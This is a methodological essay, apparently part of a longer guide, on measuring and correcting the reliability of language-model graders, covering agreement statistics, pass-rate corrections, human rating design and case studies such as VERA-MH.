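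Researchers often calculate agreement with some condition, such as the task, held fixed and don't say so. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two trained people and seven language models mark 120 pieces of Chinese writing by 30 students. For emails, the reliability of one human marker was 0.85 when the writing task stayed the same, but 0.54 when the score had to generalise to other email tasks. For one language model, it fell from 0.65 to 0.29. Students who did well on one task did not always do well on another, which agreement between two markers on the same task cannot show.

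Researchers disagree about how to treat graders. Anand treats them as a sample, and names the group they stand for. Messing classes them as fixed, because people usually choose them on purpose, but still adds the variation between them to the interval. If the panel itself is all that matters, that interval is too cautious and contains the true value 99% to 100% of the time. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues take a middle course. They assume a limited pool of K graders from which the evaluator uses k, and give the error from differences in strictness as

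V(grader)/k × (K − k)/(K − 1)

With one grader from a pool of five, the error is the full V(grader). With three graders it is a sixth of that, and with all five it is zero, because no grader in the pool is left out.

Treating the grader as random makes more sense for a public claim that one assistant handles refunds better than another. Readers will take the claim to be about refunds and would be surprised to learn that an equally good grader reverses it. A company that only wants to track its own assistant from month to month can reasonably treat its grader as fixed.

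### Errors that graders share

Even the random view can overstate a panel's reliability, because language models are not independent draws from a population of graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine graders on 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent graders. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth fewer than three.

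This can be reconciled with a check by Anand, who averaged graders in groups of two and three and found that the system-by-grader variance fell almost exactly in proportion to group size. The check measures differences between graders, which average out, but errors that all graders share never appear as differences. If every grader likes long replies, a wordy system scores higher with all of them, and the formula counts its advantage as a real difference between systems. Reply length explained 13% to 17% of the variation between systems on Anand's public benchmarks.

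More graders and scenarios can therefore raise reliability much more than accuracy. On the news summaries, going from one grader and 10 articles to nine graders and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' ordering of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

A panel should at least include models from different developers. In a separate test with five open-weight graders, Anand found that models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family. Serving one model through two providers added almost no variety.

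### Running the grader again or running the system again

The remainder of 0.50 combines three-way interactions with random changes in the grader's ratings, and only repeated ratings of the same reply can separate them. Suppose repeated ratings show that 0.15 of the 0.50 is random. With one grader and 20 scenarios, rating each reply five times would raise the reliability from 0.40 to 0.43. Having five different graders rate each reply once would cost about the same and raise it to 0.63. Anand found that having each grader rate a reply only once was the best use of money at every budget examined.

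Repeated ratings are still useful for measuring a grader's consistency, if the grader produces a new rating each time. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeated calls returned a stored copy of the earlier answer because the service relaying the requests was saving responses. Anand noticed this, and would otherwise have concluded that the graders were perfectly consistent.

If every grader rates the same single reply to a scenario, random variation in that reply counts as part of the system-by-scenario variance. Adding graders can't reduce this variation, but generating more replies can. Wang found that, for two versions of a model from the same starting point on a coding benchmark, rerunning the models added about six times as much noise as the choice of tasks.

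### Using a pilot study to divide the budget

A team can estimate the variances with a pilot study before it spends most of its money. Messing recommends a small pilot in which a broad set of plausible graders rates the same replies under the conditions that will vary in real use. The team can then use these estimates in the formulas to predict the error of any larger design.

For a fixed number of judgments B, the remainder contributes the same error however the team divides them. Only the two interaction terms matter, and their sum is smallest when

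k = √(B × V(system × grader) / V(system × scenario))

For 600 judgments of each system in the invented example, this gives about six graders.

| Design, 600 judgments per system | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 600 scenarios, one grader | 0.65 |
| 200 scenarios, three graders | 0.82 |
| 100 scenarios, six graders | 0.85 |
| 600 scenarios, six graders taking turns | 0.90 |

Anand's best designs for MT-Bench follow the same pattern. They use four graders and 30 prompts for 120 judgments, and ten graders and 108 prompts for 1,080. The formula leaves out the cost of running the system, so if each scenario is a long agent task, it makes sense to have more graders examine each attempt.

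The last row of the table uses the method that Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues propose. The graders take turns through the scenarios and each reply gets one grader, so the method needs no more judgments than using a single grader throughout. Every system must have the same grader on the same scenario. The paper proves that taking turns removes differences in strictness exactly, but only relative to the panel's average, so any fault that all the graders share remains.

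Projections also show when adding graders, wordings or repeats would reduce error only slightly. For AILuminate, Messing projected that three graders with three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Three graders with five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and cut the standard error by only a further 5%.

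### When there are few systems or graders

Variances are hard to estimate from a handful of cases. In Kishore's simulated example, the estimated variance in strictness between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. A pilot with three graders can suggest that differences between graders matter, but it can hardly show whether a team needs four graders or eight.

Testing too few systems causes a similar problem. Even with 42 systems, Anand's interval for the system variance was wider than the estimate, and the nine-grader ceiling on MT-Bench could have been from about 0.46 to 0.72. The smallest detectable difference does not depend on the system variance, and its interval extended only about 7% either side of the estimate. Anand therefore recommends reporting it as the main figure.

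No calculation can show how much error a grader adds when there is only one grader and one set of instructions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates this with KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the items of a checklist vary together. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.7% of the items wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A low value can therefore mean that the answers were similar in quality, and a high value does not prove that the grader is good.

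The refund team has one assistant at two stages of training and a single grader, so it cannot estimate any of these variances. It could have two or three other graders rate the same 40 replies and publish the gain from each. If the gain is 20 points with the original grader but 5 and −5 with the others, readers will see that it depends on the grader without needing a variance formula.

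## How much agreement a scenario score needs

Many papers use a published cut-off, such as 0.61 for kappa or 0.80 for alpha, to decide whether agreement is high enough. None of the usual cut-offs accounts for how people will use the score.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Their scale rises in steps of 0.20, with the labels "slight", "fair", "moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect". They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them for discussing a single example, in which two neurologists had judged how likely the same patients were to have multiple sclerosis.

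Kappa is 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients, so agreement was "fair" in both groups. But the original investigators wanted to compare the two cities, and that label doesn't show how much the comparison depends on the rater. The share of patients who certainly had the disease was 40 percentage points higher in Winnipeg according to the Winnipeg neurologist, but 18 points higher according to the other neurologist.

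Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha and worked on content analysis, where coders sort texts into categories, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. For the intraclass correlation (ICC), clinical researchers often follow *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. In it, Koo and Li (2016) suggest "poor" below 0.5, "moderate" up to 0.75, "good" up to 0.9 and "excellent" above that, but say that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist. Another scale, in *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*, a review of clinical guidelines, starts "excellent" just above 0.74. An ICC of 0.80 is therefore "good" on the first scale and "excellent" on the second.

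Bland says in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* that what counts as good agreement depends on the use. Kappa, and therefore the label given to it, can also change with the mix of good and bad replies. By his formula, two raters who are each right 90% of the time would have "substantial" agreement (a kappa of 0.64) if half the replies were good, but only "fair" agreement (0.25) if 95% were.

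Researchers still use these labels. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people a chatbot and told some of them that it was a stronger or weaker model than it was. A language model then sorted the users' messages into collaborative and directive ones. Its agreement with human annotators was "fair", compared with "moderate" agreement among the annotators. On one task, people who thought they had a weaker model wrote longer messages. To compare the groups, the researchers need to know whether the classifier makes the same errors on long messages as on short ones, and they can't learn that from either label.

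### Correlations

Suppose a company wants to know whether replies that its grader scores highly also get higher ratings from customers. Random error in either measure makes the correlation look weaker than it is, because it adds to the spread of the scores without making them rise and fall together. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the grader × reliability of customer ratings)

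Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If the true correlation is 0.60 and the customer ratings have a reliability of 0.80, the results are:

| Reliability of the grader | Observed correlation | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 53 |
| 0.80 | 0.48 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | 27 |

The last column gives the number of conversations needed for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at p < 0.05. Even a grader with a reliability of 0.50 is adequate for this question if the company collects about twice as many conversations. The company can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the reliability, but this widens the confidence interval by the same factor.

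The formula accounts only for unrelated errors. If a friendly tone sways both the grader and the customers, the observed correlation can be too high, and better reliability won't correct it.

### Pass rates

A pass rate needs different evidence, because errors don't cancel out in it. It depends on the grader's sensitivity (the share of true passes that it passes) and its specificity (the share of true failures that it fails):

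observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the refund team's grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. If the assistant handles half the requests correctly, the grader passes 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.60 of them. Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

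This is the Rogan–Gladen correction (1978), which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It turns the team's observed rates of 0.60 and 0.80 into 0.50 and 0.83. The assistant's corrected gain is therefore 33 points rather than 20, leaving aside the uncertainty from having only 20 scenarios.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes as its main example a grader with the same error rates. This grader would give a 30% pass rate to an assistant that failed every request and 90% to a perfect one, so it overstates true pass rates below 75% and understates those above. Kappa can't replace sensitivity and specificity here, because it doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict.

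The grader's errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in 20 of 1,000 conversations. The grader would catch about 14 of them but would also fail about 98 of the 980 good conversations, so the observed failure rate would be 11%. A company with a limit of 5% would reject an assistant whose true rate is 2%. The correction helps little here because a small error in the estimated sensitivity has a large effect. If the company put sensitivity at 0.88 instead of 0.90, the corrected pass rate would be 101%. The company would do better to have people read the 112 conversations that the grader failed and a random sample of the 888 it passed, since about six of the serious mistakes are among those 888.

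### Comparing two systems

If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This quantity is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad replies equally often. With a J of 0.60, a true difference of 20 points between two systems is measured as 12 on average. The better system still scores higher on average, but the team needs nearly three times as many scenarios to detect the difference.

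Unequal error is more dangerous. In this invented comparison, assistant B is friendlier, and the grader lets more of its bad replies through:

| | True pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 75% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 75% |
| Assistant B | 70% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 81% |

Assistant A is 5 points better, but the grader scores B 6 points higher. If both assistants had a true pass rate of 70%, the grader would still score B 9 points higher. The grader that Im studied made errors of this kind when it passed forbidden cancellations in conversations that ended politely. A grader's error rates can also change for a single system during training, as the system's replies change.

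Correcting for the grader's errors can make the comparison worse. If the team measured the grader's error rates only on assistant A's replies and applied them to both assistants, B's corrected pass rate would be 85%, and B's false lead over A would grow from 6 points to 10.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. On biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the estimates were:

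| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human-labelled samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The first two methods rank the wrong model higher with high confidence. PPI++, described below, ranks the right one higher but overestimates its lead. The grader's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones.

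Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, all with intervals. These checks would have exposed the problem in the biology comparison, but they can miss smaller ones. On maths, the two models were almost equal (a true difference of 0.3 points), and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma still scored 4.6 points lower on the raw verdicts, with an interval that excluded zero. A small observed lead is therefore weak evidence even when there is no clear difference in J.

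### Correcting an average with human ratings

Both Rogan–Gladen and its main rival need a sample of replies that people have rated as well as the grader. The rival, prediction-powered inference (PPI), does not estimate sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the grader's average differs from the human average on the sample, and subtracts that difference from the grader's average on all the other replies:

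corrected rate = grader's rate on the other replies − (grader's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the grader passes 80% of 1,000 replies. On another random sample of 100 replies, it passes 78 and people pass 80. The corrected rate is 80 − (78 − 80) = 82%.

PPI++ is a refined version that starts from the human rate and adjusts it by only part of what the grader suggests:

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the other replies − grader's rate on the sample)

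With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. The method chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval, so a poor grader gets little weight. In the example the best λ is about 0.5, which gives 81%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two approaches. They proved that when people rate a random sample, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI. Their formulas give these margins for 100 human ratings, 1,000 other replies and a true pass rate of 50%:

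| Method | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70 | Sensitivity and specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | ±9.8 points | ±9.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±13.6 points | ±5.9 points |
| PPI | ±9.1 points | ±5.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±8.0 points | ±5.0 points |

With the weaker grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than using the human ratings alone, because it uses those ratings only to estimate the grader's error rates and discards the information about how many replies people passed. Lee and colleagues calculated that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can do better than the same number of human ratings alone. At 90%, it does better only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%.

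Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen, because the share of good replies in the human-rated sample may differ from the share in the test. Suppose that, to study the grader's errors, the team has people rate equal numbers of good and bad replies. The grader passes 60% of this sample, 10 points too many. If it then passes 80% of the test replies, ordinary PPI subtracts 10 points and reports 70%, but the true rate is 83%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample and the test. The lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* on the ICML conference website describes the PPI approach as more reliable "often, though not always".

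The safest design, which avoids both problems, is for the team to draw a random sample of each system's test replies, have people rate it without seeing the grader's verdicts, and apply PPI++ to each system separately. For two systems, this requires twice as many human ratings as one shared sample, but the team doesn't have to assume that the grader treats both systems equally.

### How many human ratings

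Chen and colleagues' formula also shows how much human work a grader can save. If r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's, and the supply of other replies is unlimited, PPI++ makes m human ratings worth

m / (1 − r²)

ratings. The grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 has an r of 0.61 when half the replies are good, so 100 human ratings do the work of 160. With an r of 0.90, they do the work of about 530. With an r of 0.30, they do the work of only 110, and the grader is hardly worth running.

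A team would need about 384 human ratings to estimate a pass rate near 50% to within 5 points without a grader. With the weaker grader and unlimited other replies for it to score, the team would need about 240 ratings using PPI++ and about 640 using Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues give a much lower figure for this grader, about 200 ratings for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the observed pass rate in their example is 30%, which corrects to zero, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off.

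In practice the saving can disappear. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They treated 10% of the votes as the human-rated sample and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. For three of the six combinations of model pair and grader, intervals from the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. The 90% intervals were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, whereas a simple average of the 41 to 49 human votes would have given a width of about 0.23 to 0.26. The graders saved no human work because their J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

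The refund team doesn't need these methods, because a person can read all 40 of its replies, 20 from before training and 20 from after, in an afternoon. Correcting the grader's verdicts instead would widen the intervals a good deal. With error rates estimated from 50 good and 50 bad replies, the corrected 83% would have an interval from about 52% to 100%. The methods are useful when the test has thousands of replies and people can rate only a few hundred.

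### When people disagree

All these corrections treat the human verdict as correct. But if people disagree, a grader cannot agree with all of them, and checking it against one person understates how good it is.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of agreement on professional work, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents, from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and an automated grader built on GPT-5.

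Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores. A tie and a win therefore count as half in agreement, so those figures are not shares of identical verdicts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The grader scored 15.7 points above 50% and the experts 20.8, so the gap between them is proportionally larger than it first looks.

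The average also hides the grader's lower agreement with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models favour their own responses. The grader may be adequate for comparing two models from other companies, but it is a poor choice for comparing an OpenAI model with another company's model. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts as the main method.

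A grader can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, although agreement between people is sometimes treated as the upper limit. Suppose two experts give the same yes-or-no verdict 71% of the time, and each is independently right 82% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with either expert in 82% of cases. A grader that is right 95% of the time would agree with one of these experts in 79% of cases, and a grader that is right 85% of the time would agree in 72%. The expert's errors therefore reduce a 10-point difference in accuracy to a 7-point difference in agreement. The majority verdict of three such experts would be a much better reference, because it would be right about 92% of the time. These figures assume that a right answer exists and that the experts' errors are unrelated.

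People can also agree because they share the same expectations. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they had a stronger model rated it more highly than people who thought they had a weaker one, and the gap narrowed but remained after three tasks with the chatbot. Their performance on the tasks did not predict how their impressions changed. Human raters who serve as a reference should therefore not know which system they are rating, though this is hard to guarantee. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but the writing style could still reveal the model, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

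### Criteria with more than one right rating

Raters sometimes disagree without either being wrong. One of the refund team's criteria is that the reply offers a next step. If the assistant writes "feel free to contact us again", one careful reader might count that as a next step and another might not. A single reader might also accept either verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy.

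Teams usually make each rater choose a single verdict, which can lead a team to pick the wrong grader. Suppose that, of 100 replies, 60 clearly offer a next step, 20 clearly don't, and 20 could go either way. Raters who must choose pass all 20 borderline replies. Grader A fails those 20 but gets every clear case right, so it agrees with the raters on 80% of replies. Grader B passes the borderline replies but gets 10 of the clear ones wrong, so it agrees on 90%. The team would pick grader B, although its disagreements are all real mistakes and grader A's are all on replies that could go either way.

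Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people and graders for every reasonable rating, then comparing the sets. They proved that these sets cannot be recovered from forced choices unless the instructions say what to do when several ratings are reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option for when both answers are reasonable would be enough to recover them.

They tested the idea on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial language models as graders. On a task about toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best grader when measured against forced choices, and Mistral Small was second worst. When measured against the sets of reasonable ratings, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions about which outputs were toxic were 30% less consistent with people's. That was among the largest gaps in the study, so the choice of method will often matter less than it did here.

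With the sets, the user of the score decides how to treat borderline cases. A moderator might remove any comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, while a researcher might count only comments that are toxic on every reasonable reading. For the refund team, a clearer rubric is probably the easier solution. If it requires a next step to name a specific action, such as an exchange or an appeal, most of the 20 borderline replies will have one right answer.

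### The evidence that each use needs

| Use of the score | Agreement evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Testing whether the score rises with another measure | The reliability of both measures, and a check for anything that could sway both |
| Comparing two systems | Sensitivity and specificity for each system separately, with an interval for the difference in J |
| Stating one system's pass rate | Human ratings of a random sample of its replies, and a corrected rate with an interval |
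| Checking a pass rate against a threshold | The same, with enough human ratings for the whole interval to lie on one side of the threshold |
| Showing that serious failures are rare | Human review of every reply that the grader fails, and of a random sample of those it passes |
| Measuring a quality on which people disagree | Ratings from several qualified people who don't know which system they are rating, including every rating they would accept |

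## What a standardised grader fixes and what it does not

A team that writes its own grader has to gather all this evidence itself, and its scores are still hard to compare with anyone else's. Two companies may each report that their assistant passes 80% of scenarios but define a pass differently. A standardised grader addresses both problems because its makers settle every part of the grading procedure, check its grades against those of qualified people, and publish it for others to use unchanged.

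### What has to stay the same

| Component | What to fix | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and settings | Scores change although the tested system has not |
| Instructions | The full text that the grader receives | New wording makes the grader stricter or more lenient |
| Rubric | The criteria, with rulings on borderline cases | Two teams rate the same reply differently |
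| Scale | The possible ratings and what each one means | A 4 in one study is a 3 in another |
| Parsing | The code that finds the rating in the grader's output | Unreadable ratings count as failures in one study and disappear in another |
| Aggregation | Weights, pass mark and treatment of repeated ratings | The same ratings produce different scores |
| Human check | Who rated which replies, and how well the grader matched them | The grader makes the same mistake in every study |

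A model's name is not enough to identify it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same model with noticeably different capabilities, and that outputs can vary even with random sampling switched off. It advises evaluators to record the provider, settings and exact code version, keep logs for both the grader and the tested system, and number each version of an evaluation.

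Companies also retire models, which can force a team to replace its grader. The team can run the old and new graders on the same stored replies, preferably ones that people have rated. If the two graders' scores differ by more than the old grader's scores vary between repeated runs, the team shouldn't put scores from before and after the change on the same graph.

Rubrics need rulings on borderline cases because no list of criteria anticipates everything. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had language models label 900 chatbot responses to harmful requests as refusing, evading, complying or gibberish. The rubric did not cover responses that explained only how to prevent the harm. A ruling that these responses were evasions, not refusals, raised one grader's share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points, and reconciling three separate labelling sessions by the same grader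 added another 8.2, though the responses were the same throughout.

Standardising a grader also locks in its quality. Anand's graders distinguished between systems much more reliably with MT-Bench's own template than with a general-purpose rubric, so comparing a few versions before choosing one is worthwhile.

### Preparing the human raters

The people who check a grader also need a fixed procedure. Their training usually starts with the rubric and moves on to practice cases, where everyone rates the same few replies and then discusses the ones they rated differently. Some differences come from careless reading and others from unclear criteria, which the team can rewrite before the real ratings begin. The final agreement figure should exclude the practice cases, because the raters have already discussed those and reached agreement.

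After training, raters should work alone, without knowing which system wrote a reply or how the grader rated it.

A rater's standards can also drift over weeks of work. Someone who has just read fifty rude replies may find a curt one polite. One check is to slip in a few replies that the rater has already rated and compare the old and new ratings. Another is to calculate agreement between raters after each batch, but this can miss drift if all the raters become more lenient together.

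Training raters raises agreement partly by teaching them the same habits. High agreement among trained raters shows that people can learn to apply the rubric consistently, but not that other experts would accept it.

### Clinicians and a grader rate the same conversations

VERA-MH tests how safely chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. Spring Health, a mental health company, developed it and publishes the code. One language model plays the user and another rates the finished conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI.

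In the first trial, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (*VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025) had 15 licensed clinicians rate a small set of simulated conversations, with at least three clinicians rating each. Two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. Belli and colleagues attribute this to limited training and unclear distinctions between the rating options.

The grader was also much more lenient than the clinicians. It chose "best practice" for 88% of its ratings, compared with 46% for the clinicians. It never rated the chatbot's behaviour "actively damaging", while the clinicians did so 7% of the time. Depending on the dimension, the grader matched individual clinicians on 41% to 60% of ratings. This is weak evidence of skill, because both would choose "best practice" about 40% of the time by chance.

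The developers then rewrote the rubric and changed how the grader applies it. The early grader received the whole rubric at once and returned its ratings, so there was no reliable way to see the reasons for them. In the new version, clinicians and the grader fill in the same form, which has 30 specific items. The most serious fault decides the rating on each dimension, so a conversation with one dangerous response is rated "high potential for harm" however good the rest of it is.

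Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested this version on 90 simulated conversations in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). Three language models each played ten user profiles with each of three chatbots. Six clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience trained on the rubric. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists then rated each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot had produced it.

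| | Early trial | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15 | 6 |
| Two clinicians give the same rating | 43% | 83% |
| Alpha among clinicians | Not reported | 0.77 (0.71 to 0.82) |
| Grader matches an individual clinician | 41% to 60%, by dimension | 83% |
| Alpha between grader and clinicians' consensus | Not reported | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87) |

The headline figures from the two studies, 57% disagreement and an alpha of 0.77, can't be compared directly because only alpha corrects for chance. The 83% agreement in the table is a fairer comparison. It comes from the later study, in which 229 of 1,350 pairs of clinicians' ratings differed. The improvement is large, but the rubric, training, raters and conversations all changed between the studies, so the contribution of each is unknown.

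Bentley and colleagues chose a minimum alpha of 0.70, whereas Krippendorff's advice would allow only tentative conclusions from 0.77.

The clinicians rated the conversations in three batches of 30, one for each chatbot, and received general feedback on their agreement after each batch. Alpha was 0.81 for the first batch, 0.78 for the first two together and 0.77 for all three. This small decline could be due to drift, or some chatbots could be harder to rate than others.

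The grader's alpha of 0.81 measures its agreement with the majority rating of three clinicians, which is a better reference than any one clinician's rating, so it does not show that the grader rates better than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues added the grader to the clinicians as another rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

Alpha was a poor guide to which of the four language models tested as graders caught the most harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha with the consensus (0.82) but caught only 77% of the ratings that clinicians had classed as "high potential for harm", while GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and caught 85%. There were only about 100 such ratings, so the gap is roughly eight ratings and could be due to chance. But even the best grader missed about one in seven, which matters a lot in a test of suicide risk.

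Agreement may also depend on which chatbot is being graded. With GPT-4o as the grader, alpha with the consensus was 0.92 for its own conversations and 0.71 for Gemini 3's. GPT-4o may favour its own style, but the clinicians also agreed with each other most on its conversations, so these may just have been easier to rate. Bentley and colleagues recommend against letting a model grade itself and suggest combining several graders.

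The rubric's structure causes another problem. One item can decide a whole dimension, so a single difference of opinion can move the rating from one end of the scale to the other. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between those two ends, "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

The test uses only ten user profiles, none of which represents anyone under 18. The 90 conversations are variations on these ten, so the intervals in the table, which treat conversations as independent, are probably too narrow. The clinicians also found the simulated users' communication only "somewhat realistic". The users' openness about their suicidal thoughts matched the instructions in just 36.5% of ratings. This weakens the test, because people who disclose little are the hardest to recognise as at risk.

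The developers ran the study, all the raters worked for Spring Health, and all the authors were employees with equity in the company. Colleagues who share an employer's training and procedures may agree with each other more than clinicians elsewhere would. The conversations, ratings and code are public, so outsiders can at least check the analysis.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes another revision of the test, with 100 user profiles and up to 35 questions, most of them answered yes or no. On each dimension, the grader checks for the most serious faults first and stops when it finds one, which shows developers exactly what went wrong. Belli and colleagues compare the test with HealthBench, another health benchmark that uses a grader in place of clinicians. They cite the agreement figures from the 90 conversations to support the new version, but Bentley and colleagues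 say that updated versions need their own validation.

### One whole rubric or many small questions

VERA-MH's developers credit part of their improvement to breaking the rubric into separate questions. But *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, found that splitting made graders worse. The study compared several ways of using the same rubric. In the simplest, the grader reads the whole rubric once and gives one score. In another, a language model first splits the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, and a program sets their weights using artificial examples.

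They tested the two methods on 235 school essays and on a set of chatbot responses to harmful requests, all of which people had already scored. The table gives the average distance between the grader's score and the human score, as a percentage of the scale.

| Grader | Essays, whole rubric | Essays, split rubric | Harmful requests, whole rubric | Harmful requests, split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
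| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 14.2% | 11.4% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 18.0% | 13.3% | 38.7% |

The whole rubric did better in all ten comparisons, although the difference for GPT-4.1 on essays was negligible. Dev and colleagues suspect that the split rubrics fitted the artificial examples too closely. The models were fairly old and mostly from OpenAI, and they did not reason before answering, so today's graders may behave differently.

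*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published graders that judge whether a chatbot gave harmful help. Five ran on the same language model, and the sixth, HarmBench, has its own trained classifier. The most accurate was JADES, which turns each request into several weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 responses in one dataset and 95.2% of 330 in another. It wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the harmless responses in the two datasets as harmful.

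JailbreakBench, which asks the model for one overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second dataset. Only 73 of those 330 responses were harmful, so a grader that called everything harmless would have agreed with people on 78%. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench flagged about 85 responses as harmful, about 30 of them wrongly.

Each of the two datasets came from the makers of one of the six graders, who may have built their own idea of harm into the labels. JADES's makers supplied the first, which could have helped JADES on that dataset. Its win on the second is more convincing because the makers of another of the graders supplied that one.

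The two studies broke grading down differently, which helps reconcile their results. In Dev and colleagues' experiment, a model divided a general rubric into criteria and applied the same ones to every response. JADES writes new sub-questions for each request, so they can cover specific content. Dev and colleagues' results on biology questions fit this explanation. Experts listed the points each answer should contain, and a grader checked them one at a time. This reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%, but raised GPT-4.1's from 12.0% to 14.4%. The confidence intervals overlap in all three cases.

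Dev and colleagues have the better evidence on the effect of splitting a rubric into separate questions, because they held its content constant, whereas Mu compared complete graders that also differ in their definitions of harm. Dev and colleagues recommend using the whole rubric by default, which seems sensible, and separate questions for small models or long lists of specific points. The refund team could try both on its 40 replies, but with so few it would detect only a large difference.

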